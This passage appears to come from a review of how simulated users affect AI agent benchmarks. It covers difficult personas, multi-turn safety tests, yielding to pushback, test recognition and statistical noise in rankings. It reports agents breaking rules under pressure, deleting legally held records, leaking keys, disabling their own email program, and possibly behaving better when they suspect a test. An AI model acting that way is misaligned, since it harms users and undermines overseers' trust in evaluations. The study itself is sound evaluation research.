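The search often converged on users who hold back a fallback option or a second request until a certain point. Others hesitate just when the agent asks for confirmation. A few make their requests in an order where the first action blocks a later one, as Yusuf Rossi did by accident with his keyboard and thermostat.

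The tactics didn't transfer well between agents. Users that the search had tailored to GPT-5.4 nano or Gemini 3.8 Flash had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a user tailored to Sol did. Sharma and colleagues also reran the four difficult users from Shim and colleagues. In the shop, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 54% to 62% of single runs with them, about the same as with the ordinary user. The exception was impossible requests in MultiWOZ, which cut Gemini's success from 94.0% to 65.2%. A fixed list of difficult users may therefore miss what makes a new agent fail.

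StressSim searches for something close to the worst case, though. It shows how badly an agent can do with a plausible customer, but gives little evidence of how often such customers turn up.

### Could any agent have passed?

A customer who never gives the order number may be impossible to help, in which case a low score doesn't measure the agent's ability. Persona prompts can easily create such customers. One in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a customer who wants an exchange, then tells the model playing the customer, "Your goal is to derail the agent's standard operating procedure", which turns a difficult manner into a second goal.

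It is not always obvious when a trait changes what a simulated user wants as well as how they behave. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of conversations reaching the user's goal ranged from 67.0% with the easiest persona to 51.2% with a "budget-conscious" one. But wanting to spend less is a preference that can rule out options another user would accept, so the budget-conscious persona's goal may simply be harder to meet. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) warns of the same problem in simulated users for recommendation systems.

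*UserProxyBench* (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and varied the simulated user. The agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower in conversations where the user strayed from its goal, but only 4 points lower where the user revealed facts too early.

Such errors can be rare with ordinary users. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a customer-service test, found user errors serious enough to block the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. Difficult users need closer checking. Shim and colleagues track which facts the user has passed on, stop the user from leaving early, and rerun any conversation where a fact is missing. In UserSWE, people can read the user's messages before they go out and fix the rule or prompt that produced any unfair ones. The whole review took 50 hours.

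StressSim relies on a language model to judge whether conversations are valid. On 100 conversations, the model agreed fairly well with two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on whether the user had given all the necessary information (0.34 and 0.74), mostly because the model rejected conversations that the people accepted.

Throwing out invalid conversations can also hide the agent's failures. An agent that acts too soon, or gives up after two messages, may end the conversation before the user has mentioned everything. The conversation is then counted as invalid because the user left something out, even though the agent caused the omission. Something like this may have happened to GPT-5.4 nano in the shop. With an angry user, only 46% of its conversations were valid at the first attempt, against 86% with the ordinary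 user, but its success rate in the valid ones was higher, at 37.6% against 26.8%. Anger is unlikely to have helped the agent, so the higher rate may be due to failures being thrown out.

A conversation can also pass every check and still be unfair to the agent. In an example that Sharma and colleagues give of a representative failure, the simulated user books a restaurant for Sunday and then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The question is about a train, which the user hasn't mentioned. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00, and the user doesn't object. The agent shouldn't have changed a confirmed booking without asking, but most people would have noticed the mistake and complained.

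The best evidence that a task is possible with a difficult user is that some agent has completed it with that user. On the shop tasks with StressSim's user, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 67% chance of succeeding in at least one of four runs, down from 79% with the ordinary user, so most of those tasks were possible. Kimi K2.6's chance fell from 84% to 59%. The tasks that Kimi never solved could be impossible with that user or merely hard, and the simplest way to find out would be to have a person attempt them.

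## How the user's intent and persistence affect safety results

The difficult users in UserSWE and StressSim still want something legitimate, such as a bug fix or an exchange. A safety test also needs users who want something harmful, and well-meaning users whose requests would do harm if the agent carried them out carelessly. Testing with a single prompt can give misleading results for both groups.

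Single-prompt tests can make an agent look too safe when the user is malicious, because they miss what happens when someone spreads a harmful aim over several requests that look innocent separately, or asks again after a refusal. They can also make an agent look too dangerous when the user means well. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and one large folder could be either old backups or the only copy of something important. In a conversation, the agent can ask which it is. With a single prompt, the agent has to guess or leave the folder alone, and a wrong guess counts as unsafe even though the user would have prevented it.

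### HAICOSYSTEM: one turn against several

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with both kinds of user. It ran 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and education, each with five user profiles and twelve models. GPT-4o played the user, made up the results of the agent's tool calls and judged whether the run was risky. The agent couldn't see the user's goal, and the user couldn't see the agent's tools. In one run, a medical agent prescribed a controlled drug at the user's request without checking anything.

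Zhou and colleagues found that 62% of more than 8,000 runs were risky. Rates for the twelve models, all of them now old, ranged from 49% to 71%. When the agent had tools, most models did worse with malicious users than with benign ones, but the two kinds of user appear in different scenarios, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. The paper also describes a benign user who kept the agent from acting unsafely by supplying the information it asked for, though this is an example and not a measured rate.

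They directly compared single-turn and multi-turn runs in 39 scenarios drawn from three published collections of harmful prompts. All the scenarios had malicious users and no tools, and GPT-4-turbo was the only agent. For DAN, the oldest collection, up to three times as many multi-turn runs as single-turn runs were risky. Risk also rose with multiple turns for PAP, but not for WildTeaming.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo's safety training had covered the DAN and PAP prompts, while WildTeaming was released after the model. If so, the comparison mostly shows the effect of training on the older prompts. The results on WildTeaming, the only collection that can't have been in that training, show no sign that extra turns made the model less safe.

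More turns also mean more chances to fail. If an agent has a probability $p$ of doing something unsafe at each turn, independently of what came before, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each turn independently gives an attacker a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% over one turn and 41% over five. Persistence therefore increases the risk, but the increase doesn't mean that earlier turns made the agent more likely to fail on later ones.

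### Malicious and well-meaning users of agents with real tools

Unlike HAICOSYSTEM, whose tools were imaginary, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a real browser, command line, file system and code interpreter in a sealed environment. Agents also have a messaging tool for talking to simulated colleagues and customers. In some of the 356 tasks, the user is malicious. In others, the user is benign but a simulated colleague or customer is malicious. In the rest, everyone means well but the easiest solution is unsafe. In one task of this last kind, GPT-4o writes a secret access key into a shared codebase.

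A language-model judge rated as unsafe between 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 73% (o3-mini) of the runs that reached the risky step. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in only 30% of runs with a malicious user, one of the lowest rates among the seven models, but in 85.7% of runs where everyone meant well, the highest rate. A benchmark containing only malicious requests would have made it look like one of the safest models. Its training had evidently made it better at refusing malicious users than at noticing harmful outcomes.

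These rates exclude the 35% to 49% of runs that failed before the agent met anything dangerous. The judge was also lenient. When two people read 100 of GPT-4o's runs, they rated 72% as unsafe, twice as many as the judge did.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to harmful requests that follow harmless ones. The agent works on office files for a user who first asks for ordinary edits and later for something dangerous, such as weakening an approval rule. A run counts as a failure only if the file ends up in an unsafe state, regardless of what the agent says about it. Across 157 sequences, nine models failed 44.4% of the time, with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite highest (92.9%). GPT-5.3 running inside OpenAI's Codex failed only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the harmless work, so its low rate may partly reflect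 inaction.

Showing that the harmless opening caused these failures requires a comparison with the same request made at the start. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite effect, with agents becoming safer after ordinary turns that have nothing to do with safety. Most agent safety benchmarks open with the harmful request, so they may overstate the risk of the same request in the middle of a working session. Whether earlier turns make agents more or less safe probably depends on whether those turns were leading up to the harmful request.

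*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five models tested did more harmful work for an adaptive malicious user than in response to single prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 32.3 out of 100 with the adaptive user and 16.0 with single prompts. However, the adaptive-user scores are the best of up to ten attempts.

People can find failures that no simulated user was told to look for. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email, a command line and long-term memory. The paper describes eleven cases in which agents failed and several unsuccessful attempts to make them fail. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without making sure that the secret was gone. Case studies like these show that a failure is possible, but they can't be used to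 estimate how often it happens.

### A user who asks why

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, come closest to measuring how a well-meaning user prevents harm. They gave agents a command line, files and a database, then set them three tasks that nobody could finish without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent has to bring a store of records below a size limit, which it can only do by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe choice is to stop and report the problem.

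Three open-weight models working alone broke the rule in 38.9% of runs, and in 68.8% when extra instructions told them to keep going until the task was done. The researchers kept those instructions and added a user who spoke each time the agent finished a step. Violations fell to 41.7% when the user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done and why, but only to 65.3% when the user expressed trust and told the agent to handle it.

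The questions themselves may have reduced violations less than this contrast suggests. Lee and colleagues also tested a user who gave no response and one who said only "Okay, continue." Their pooled figures imply violation rates of about 47% and 49% with these two. The rate with the questioning user was five to seven points lower, which could be chance with 144 runs per condition. Much of the improvement on 68.8% may therefore come from features shared by all the runs with a user, such as the interruptions and a one-time approval step before the first change. The trusting user seems to have cancelled that benefit.

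All of these user messages are scripted. This does little harm when the message is "why did you do that?", which fits almost any action. But the scripted user then approves whatever answer the agent gives. A real supervisor who heard that the agent was about to delete legally protected records would be very unlikely to approve, so an attentive user probably helps more than the test shows.

Some of these violations don't require a conversation. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 439 pairs of runs in which the agent broke a rule only when told to persist. In half of them, the agent broke the rule before receiving any reminder to continue, so a single prompt with the same opening instructions would presumably have revealed the violation.

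### Static tests and tests that adapt to the model

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies tests by how much their makers learn from the model being tested. People or language models write static tests from prior knowledge, and every model gets the same test. Offline methods use responses the tested model has already given, either by training on past conversations or by having another language model read the conversation so far and write the next message. Online methods try a message, check whether it caused the target failure, and use the result to write better messages.

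By this definition, an ordinary simulated user is an offline method, because it responds to the conversation but does not learn which messages make the tested model fail. StressSim is closer to an online method, because it searches for difficult behaviour separately for each agent.

The experiments used five chat models without tools, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of test produced two failures: contradicting a correct answer after the user disputes it, and ignoring a preference the user stated earlier. The online figure comes from the better of two versions, one that writes a single user message and one that writes two.

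| Model | Contradicts itself, static | Contradicts itself, online | Ignores preference, static | Ignores preference, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

The static tests for self-contradiction date from February 2024 and found almost nothing wrong with the newer models, but the online method exposed the weakness in those models within a few thousand queries. A perfect score on an old test may only mean that developers have fixed the failures it covers.

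The static tests for ignored preferences remained effective for longer, and they beat the online method on three of the five models. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test cases, so each case counts for five percentage points. Even so, static tests don't always lose their effectiveness as quickly as the self-contradiction results suggest.

In a third task, producing harmful text, the online method succeeded 77% of the time on average when it wrote a single message, but only 35% when it wrote two. Its success came from learning from earlier attempts on the same model rather than from longer conversations. A simulated user doesn't learn this way unless someone builds it in. The search also tended to settle on one successful pattern. A tester could put that pattern in a fixed script and get much the same result, until the next model learned to handle it.

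These percentages come from a deliberate search for failures, so they can't tell us how often ordinary users would run into them.

### Yielding to repeated pushback

An agent that never changes its mind can't be corrected, so a test of pushback needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used both. They picked questions that a model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly, and had a scripted user argue for a different answer. If $H$ is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and $F$ the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong, its ability to tell them apart is

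$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that gives way to 80% of users who are right and 25% of those who are wrong scores about 1.5. One that gives way to 97% and 90% scores about 0.6, although it accepts more valid corrections.

Two GPT-6 models gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations and had $d'$ scores between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models gave in to a user who was wrong in 53% to 81% of conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. When the user asked for a second look without proposing another answer, models abandoned correct answers at most 21% of the time.

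Persistence led to surprisingly few additional failures. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and set of questions, the model was most likely to give way at the first challenge. This is partly because a conversation reaches a third challenge only if the model has already held out twice. Every extra challenge still adds some chance of giving way, but a test with one challenge would catch most of the failures.

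The same models behaved very differently when they had a customer's account to protect. As customer-service agents, they were allowed to change the account's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never changed it without confirmation in 960 conversations each, including Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer. Ministral 3B changed it without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. No model did so in the 1,260 conversations where the user merely repeated the request.

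So a chat test of pushback can be a very poor predictor of how an agent will act. The account test was easy, however. It had only 30 scenarios, all from one template, and the system message stated whether the customer had passed the check. An agent that has to work out whether a user is entitled to something may give in to pressure more easily.

*XYEval* (2026) gives a less clear-cut example with a live simulated user. It modifies τ²-bench so that the user makes an unhelpful suggestion, which the user normally drops as soon as the agent objects. When the user instead insisted until the agent explained what was wrong with the suggestion, results fell further in most domains. Some agents ended an angry exchange by handing the customer to a human for no good reason.

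An agent's earlier actions also seem to affect how it responds to later pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a DeepSeek model followed a rule despite a manager's order to break it 25% of the time if nobody had pressed it before, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager once. A Kimi model that had broken a rule corrected itself after a neutral question 62% of the time, but only 20% of the time if pressure had caused the violation. The 95% figure covers only runs in which the agent had already resisted, and those may have been the easier cases. But if the effect is real, testing an agent with a recorded history could give a misleading result, because the agent didn't make the earlier decision itself.

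### Recognising an artificial user

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make tests harder to detect by starting them inside real conversations. They cut off recorded coding sessions partway through and had a language model write the user's messages and the tool results for up to three more exchanges. For comparison, they also had it generate sessions from scratch.

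The same language model then compared each transcript with real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, close to the 43% for the untouched originals, but the invented sessions only 29% of the time. The continued sessions were built on ten originals, and a model judging messages it wrote itself may miss oddities that another model would notice. An invented session also has an invented task and invented files, so the simulated user isn't necessarily the reason for its low score.

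Agents remarked that they might be in a test in only five of 900 continued sessions, and never stated it definitely. The rate in real sessions was one in 100. Two of the five remarks came from Kimi K3 and concerned a locked file and a fake-looking identifier, not the user. These counts are a lower limit, because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

No published study seems to have compared how easily agents recognise fixed scripts and simulated users on the same tasks. Either could be easier to recognise. A script can use a real person's words, but if the agent asks a direct question and the next message doesn't answer it, the agent can tell that the messages are scripted. A simulated user answers the question, though often in a style that real users seldom have. An agent given a recorded history may notice that it didn't write the earlier replies, a possibility that Lim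 and Neo mention but didn't measure.

If recognition rates do differ, they will distort any comparison between the methods. Let $u_0$ be the agent's unsafe rate when it suspects nothing, $u_1$ its rate when it suspects a test, and $r$ the share of runs in which it does. The test then measures

$$u = (1-r)\,u_0 + r\,u_1.$$

Suppose an agent is unsafe in 40% of runs when it suspects nothing and 10% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the scripted runs and a fifth of the simulated ones, it will be unsafe in 25% of scripted runs and 34% of simulated ones. The gap arises only because the script is easier to recognize as a test, but a tester might conclude that conversation makes the agent more dangerous. The error would be reversed if the simulated user were easier to recognize, or if the agent took more risks when it suspected a test.

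## How interaction changes scores, rankings and their uncertainty

A single-prompt test shows whether the agent succeeded. In a conversation, the agent can fail, get feedback and try again, so an evaluator can also measure how many turns it needed and how often the user had to correct it. These measures can change which agent looks best. The user's messages also vary between runs, which adds noise, and some reported changes in rank are smaller than that noise.

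### Success after each turn

UserSWE, the October 2026 bug-fixing benchmark that keeps facts fixed while personas change, runs its software tests after every turn. Wu and colleagues allowed up to five turns on the 50 tasks with one bug and up to eight on the 22 tasks with two. Each of the 11 agents combines a model with a coding program such as Claude Code or Codex. The last column gives a score, explained below, that rewards early success.

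| Agent | Solved within 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | Length-discounted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.640 (0.553 to 0.722) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 0.593 (0.499 to 0.684) |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.569 (0.486 to 0.649) |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 (0.481 to 0.639) |
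| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 0.537 (0.450 to 0.621) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7% | 36.1% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.500 (0.412 to 0.587) |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.4% | 37.5% | 51.4% | 63.9% | 65.3% | 0.496 (0.403 to 0.587) |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 15.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 0.458 (0.366 to 0.551) |
| Hunyuan-4.0-preview | 9.7% | 30.6% | 48.6% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 0.457 (0.369 to 0.545) |
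| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 11.1% | 31.9% | 43.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.456 (0.370 to 0.542) |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 (0.301 to 0.485) |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after the first turn, and Claude Opus 5 led from the second turn to the sixth. Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra tied on the seventh turn, and GPT-6-Astra finished first. Fable refused some tasks, and these count as failures.

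The first column differs from a single-prompt result because the user's first message gives only part of the available information. In two-bug tasks, the user also mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first, so no agent can solve these tasks in one turn. This limits the figures in that column to 50 tasks out of 72, or 69.4%.

To compare the four leading agents on single prompts, Wu and colleagues ran them on 42 other tasks from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench-Live. Fable solved 78.6%, Opus 5 64.3%, GPT-6-Astra 61.9% and Grok-4.6 59.5%. This ranking is nearly the same as the one after one turn in UserSWE, and quite different from the one after eight. But because the tasks are different, the comparison can't show how much of the change in ranking comes from the conversation.

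### Rewarding early success

If the limit is $K$ turns and the agent solves a task after $k$, its length-discounted score for that task is

$$\frac{K+1-k}{K},$$

and if it never solves the task it scores 0. With a limit of five turns, success on the second turn scores $(5+1-2)/5 = 0.8$, and success on the fifth scores 0.2. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. An agent that asks a useful question first and then fixes the bug has used 1.5 turns and scores 0.9, so asking costs less than a failed attempt.

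When all turns count fully, this score is the average of the agent's results at every possible turn limit. If the maximum is five turns, an agent that succeeds on the second turn would fail with a limit of one and pass with a limit of two, three, four or five, so it scores 0.8. This average gives every limit equal weight, which does not suit every user. An agent that solves 30% of tasks on the first turn and never solves the rest scores 0.3, while one that solves every task on the fifth turn scores only 0.2. Someone who mainly wants the bug fixed would prefer the second agent.

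SWE-Together measures the user's effort by counting corrections rather than turns. When the user mentions a second bug, that adds at least one turn however good the agent is, but it isn't a correction. The two benchmarks' measures of effort also don't always follow the success rate. In SWE-Together, GLM-5.2 succeeded slightly less often than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly fewer corrections.

### Which leads are larger than the noise

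The percentages in UserSWE represent small numbers of tasks. After one turn, Fable had solved 23, Opus 5 18 and GPT-6-Astra nine. Fable's lead over GPT-6-Astra is probably real. Even if the two solved no tasks in common, a split as uneven as 23 to nine would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Fable's lead over Opus 5 is less certain. Even in the most favourable case, where Fable solved every task Opus 5 did plus five more, chance would produce such a gap about 6% of the time.

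After eight turns, the four leading agents had solved between 55 and 59 tasks. GPT-6-Astra finished one task ahead of Opus 5 and four ahead of Fable, and either lead could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that Fable starts ahead of GPT-6-Astra and then loses its advantage, but not that GPT-6-Astra ends up better.

Fable's lead on the single-prompt tasks is also less certain than it looks. It solved 33 of the 42, six more than Opus 5. If Opus 5 solved none of the tasks that Fable missed, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If Opus 5 solved just one of them, the figure rises to 7%.

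Wu and colleagues tested all 55 pairs of agents, comparing their results task by task and correcting for the number of comparisons. The length-discounted score separated 17 pairs, while success after one turn and final success each separated only five. The length-discounted score separated more pairs because it also uses the turn on which each agent succeeded. On that score, the intervals of the top four agents overlap heavily, while Opus 5's interval lies entirely above those of the bottom four.

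### Consistency over repeated runs

τ-bench's pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, measures how consistent an agent is. If an agent completes one particular task in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will succeed four times in a row with probability

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

An agent's pass^4 on a whole benchmark also depends on how its successes are spread across the tasks. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 24%, while one that always completes 70% of the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^4 of 70%, although both have the same average success rate.

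Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o's average success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 61.2%. If it had had that same chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. GPT-4o must have been reliable on a fair number of tasks and erratic on others.

*AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, shows that a stable average can hide differences between runs. It ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of a task and a persona. The overall score hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed the final check every time on 15 of the combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

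When two agents perform similarly, their order can depend on the measure. In SWE-Together, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate, but GPT-5.5 was 2 points ahead on tasks solved in both runs. Opus 4.6 was ahead, 58% to 55%, when Wu and colleagues averaged each task's two scores before applying the pass mark. With 109 tasks, these gaps amount to two or three tasks, so they are weak evidence that either agent is better.

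### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change an agent's score without any change in the agent.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks chosen | The set happens to contain many bugs of a kind the agent handles well | More tasks, or the same tasks for every agent |
| The agent's randomness | It searches one file in one run and a whole folder in the next | More runs |
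| The simulated user's randomness | It mentions two exchanges together in one run and separately in the next | More runs |
| The model playing the user | One model gives requirements singly, another in groups | Tests with several models, reported separately |

An agent's own randomness makes its scores vary considerably even when the user sends only the first message. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two coding programs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated every combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

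Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help, because the software that runs large models isn't perfectly repeatable. In one pair of runs at that setting, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

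So although τ-bench ran its agents at temperature 0, they may have started a good deal of the variation between runs themselves.

It is harder to say how much a simulated user adds. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), repeated runs of the same task agreed less in conversation (Cohen's kappa of about 0.46) than in tests on websites and apps (at least 0.63). The simulated user probably explains part of the difference, but the conversations also involved different tasks.

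A language-model judge adds its own noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had its judge score the same finished runs three times, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two agents. When the runs themselves were repeated with the same two models, including a new run of the simulated user, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repetitions are too few to measure these standard deviations precisely, but the judge's contribution clearly isn't negligible.

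### How wide an interval is

Suppose an agent solves 25% of 75 tasks, roughly the result of the best agents in SWE-INTERACT. With one run per task, the usual 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{75}} \approx 0.098$$

on either side, or about 10 percentage points. The agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%.

Whether more runs would narrow the interval depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose there are $n$ tasks with $r$ runs of each, spread evenly over $m$ user models. If $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between tasks, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between runs of the same task and $\sigma_M^2$ the variance between user models, the variance of the overall score is approximately

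$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{m}.$$

Running each task more times reduces only the variation between runs. If the agent has a 25% chance of solving each of the 75 tasks, all the variation is between runs, and four runs per task narrow the interval from ±10 points to ±5. If it always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never solves the others, extra runs don't narrow it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, to measure where a benchmark lies between these extremes.

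The published intervals for SWE-INTERACT are probably somewhat too narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent twice on 75 tasks but computed the intervals as if there had been 150 separate tasks, which gives a margin of about 7 points either way. Two runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the correct margin is between 7 and 10 points.

### A different model as the user

The two SWE-INTERACT runs also used different models as the user. Each cell gives the result with Claude Opus 4.7 first, then the result with GPT 5.5.

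| Agent | Success rate | Exchanges | Commands the user ran to inspect the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 25.3% → 24.0% | 7.0 → 12.9 | 24 → 120 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.7% → 30.7% | 6.9 → 11.8 | 19 → 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% → 14.7% | 3.0 → 3.7 | 5 → 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% → 20.0% | 6.5 → 9.9 | 18 → 61 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% → 17.6% | 7.8 → 14.7 | 23 → 116 |

GPT 5.5 was the best agent when Opus 4.7 simulated the user, but Opus 4.8 was the best when GPT 5.5 did. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the choice of user model substantially affects the agents' performance, and suggest that the GPT 5.5 user's more thorough feedback led to better final work.

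The scores don't establish either point. Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 points behind GPT 5.5 to 6.7 points ahead, a swing of 9.3 points before rounding. Scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' study typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.9 points over 75 tasks. If SWE-INTERACT is similarly noisy, a swing calculated from four scores has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so noise could easily produce a swing of 9.3. The five agents together solved 73 tasks with one user and 80 with the other, a difference that is also well within noise. But the user's behaviour clearly changed, so the agents took a different test even if their scores happened to be similar.

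*Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on an open model of the same name, provides stronger evidence that the user model can change a ranking. It tested four agents on τ²-bench with each of three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer, running each task four times. GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of the shop tasks with Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. INTELLECT-3 rose only from 68.4% to 75.7%, so GLM-4.5-Air went from 11.4 points behind it to 5 points ahead. With four runs of each of the 114 shop tasks, the standard error of this 16.4-point swing from run-to-run noise is at most about 4.7 points. The swing is very unlikely to be chance, even though it is the most extreme of several dozen possible comparisons.

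Other parts of the ranking were stable. In the telecom domain, the four agents ranked in the same order with every simulated customer. In the airline domain, the top agent changed once, but the difference was half a point on 50 tasks, which is too small to be meaningful. All four agents scored highest in every domain with Sonnet 5 as the customer. Published τ²-bench scores are therefore hard to compare, because developers use different customer models and some don't report which one they used.

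In *UserProxyBench*, GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven user models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found a range of about nine points on the original τ-bench.

Some studies found that changing the user model had a smaller effect. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models, though it was 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. *BizAgentBench* (2026) reports little difference between user models when Qwen3.8-27B was the agent. The benchmark's prompt specifies the order of the customer's actions, which leaves the user model less to decide. In a *HAS-Bench* (2026) test on 60 tasks, the user's participation helped the agent with every user model tested, but the size of the gain varied. A finding that conversation helps may therefore hold across user models even when the exact score changes.

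### Why a new user model makes a new test

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) treats the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument. When the user model changes, the task descriptions and the verifier stay the same, but the agent receives different messages at different times. If the user model gives information without being asked, the agent has less to find out.

A simulated user who departs from its instructions can make a task easier without much change in the agent's success rate. In one UserProxyBench task, the customer opens by giving his name and phone number, although his instructions tell him to wait until the agent asks. Such early disclosure changed GPT-5.5's success rate little, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

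Similarly, when Chen changed the language of τ-bench's simulated user, he found no clear difference in overall success, but the rate at which one agent's runs broke down changed by a factor of two to ten.

### What repeated and paired runs can repair

Repeated runs average out chance variation, but detecting a small difference takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator with 500 tasks and typical noise needs about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. A benchmark with 75 tasks would need several times as many.

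Pairing means giving every agent the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. This removes much of the noise from task difficulty, because a hard task usually lowers both agents' scores. In UserSWE, the standard deviation of the length-discounted score was 0.283 between tasks but only 0.073 between agents. For two agents with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across tasks and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the difference in average score is

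$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

If two agents solve 25% and 35% of 75 tasks, the interval around their 10-point difference extends almost 15 points either way without pairing. Pairing the results by task reduces that to about 10 points if their correlation is 0.5.

Pairing works less well with a simulated user than with a script, because the user may send two agents different messages from the second turn on. An evaluator can match the goal, the opening message and, as in UserSWE, the sequence of personas, but not the whole conversation.

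Neither method corrects a mistake that affects every run. In Chen's collection of 4,320 τ-bench runs, agents appeared to succeed 94.3% of the time. Chen's own program checked the database after each session ended, by which time τ-bench's scoring function had replaced the agent's changes with the reference solution. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database lowered the success rate to 65.5%. Individual agents' success rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first.

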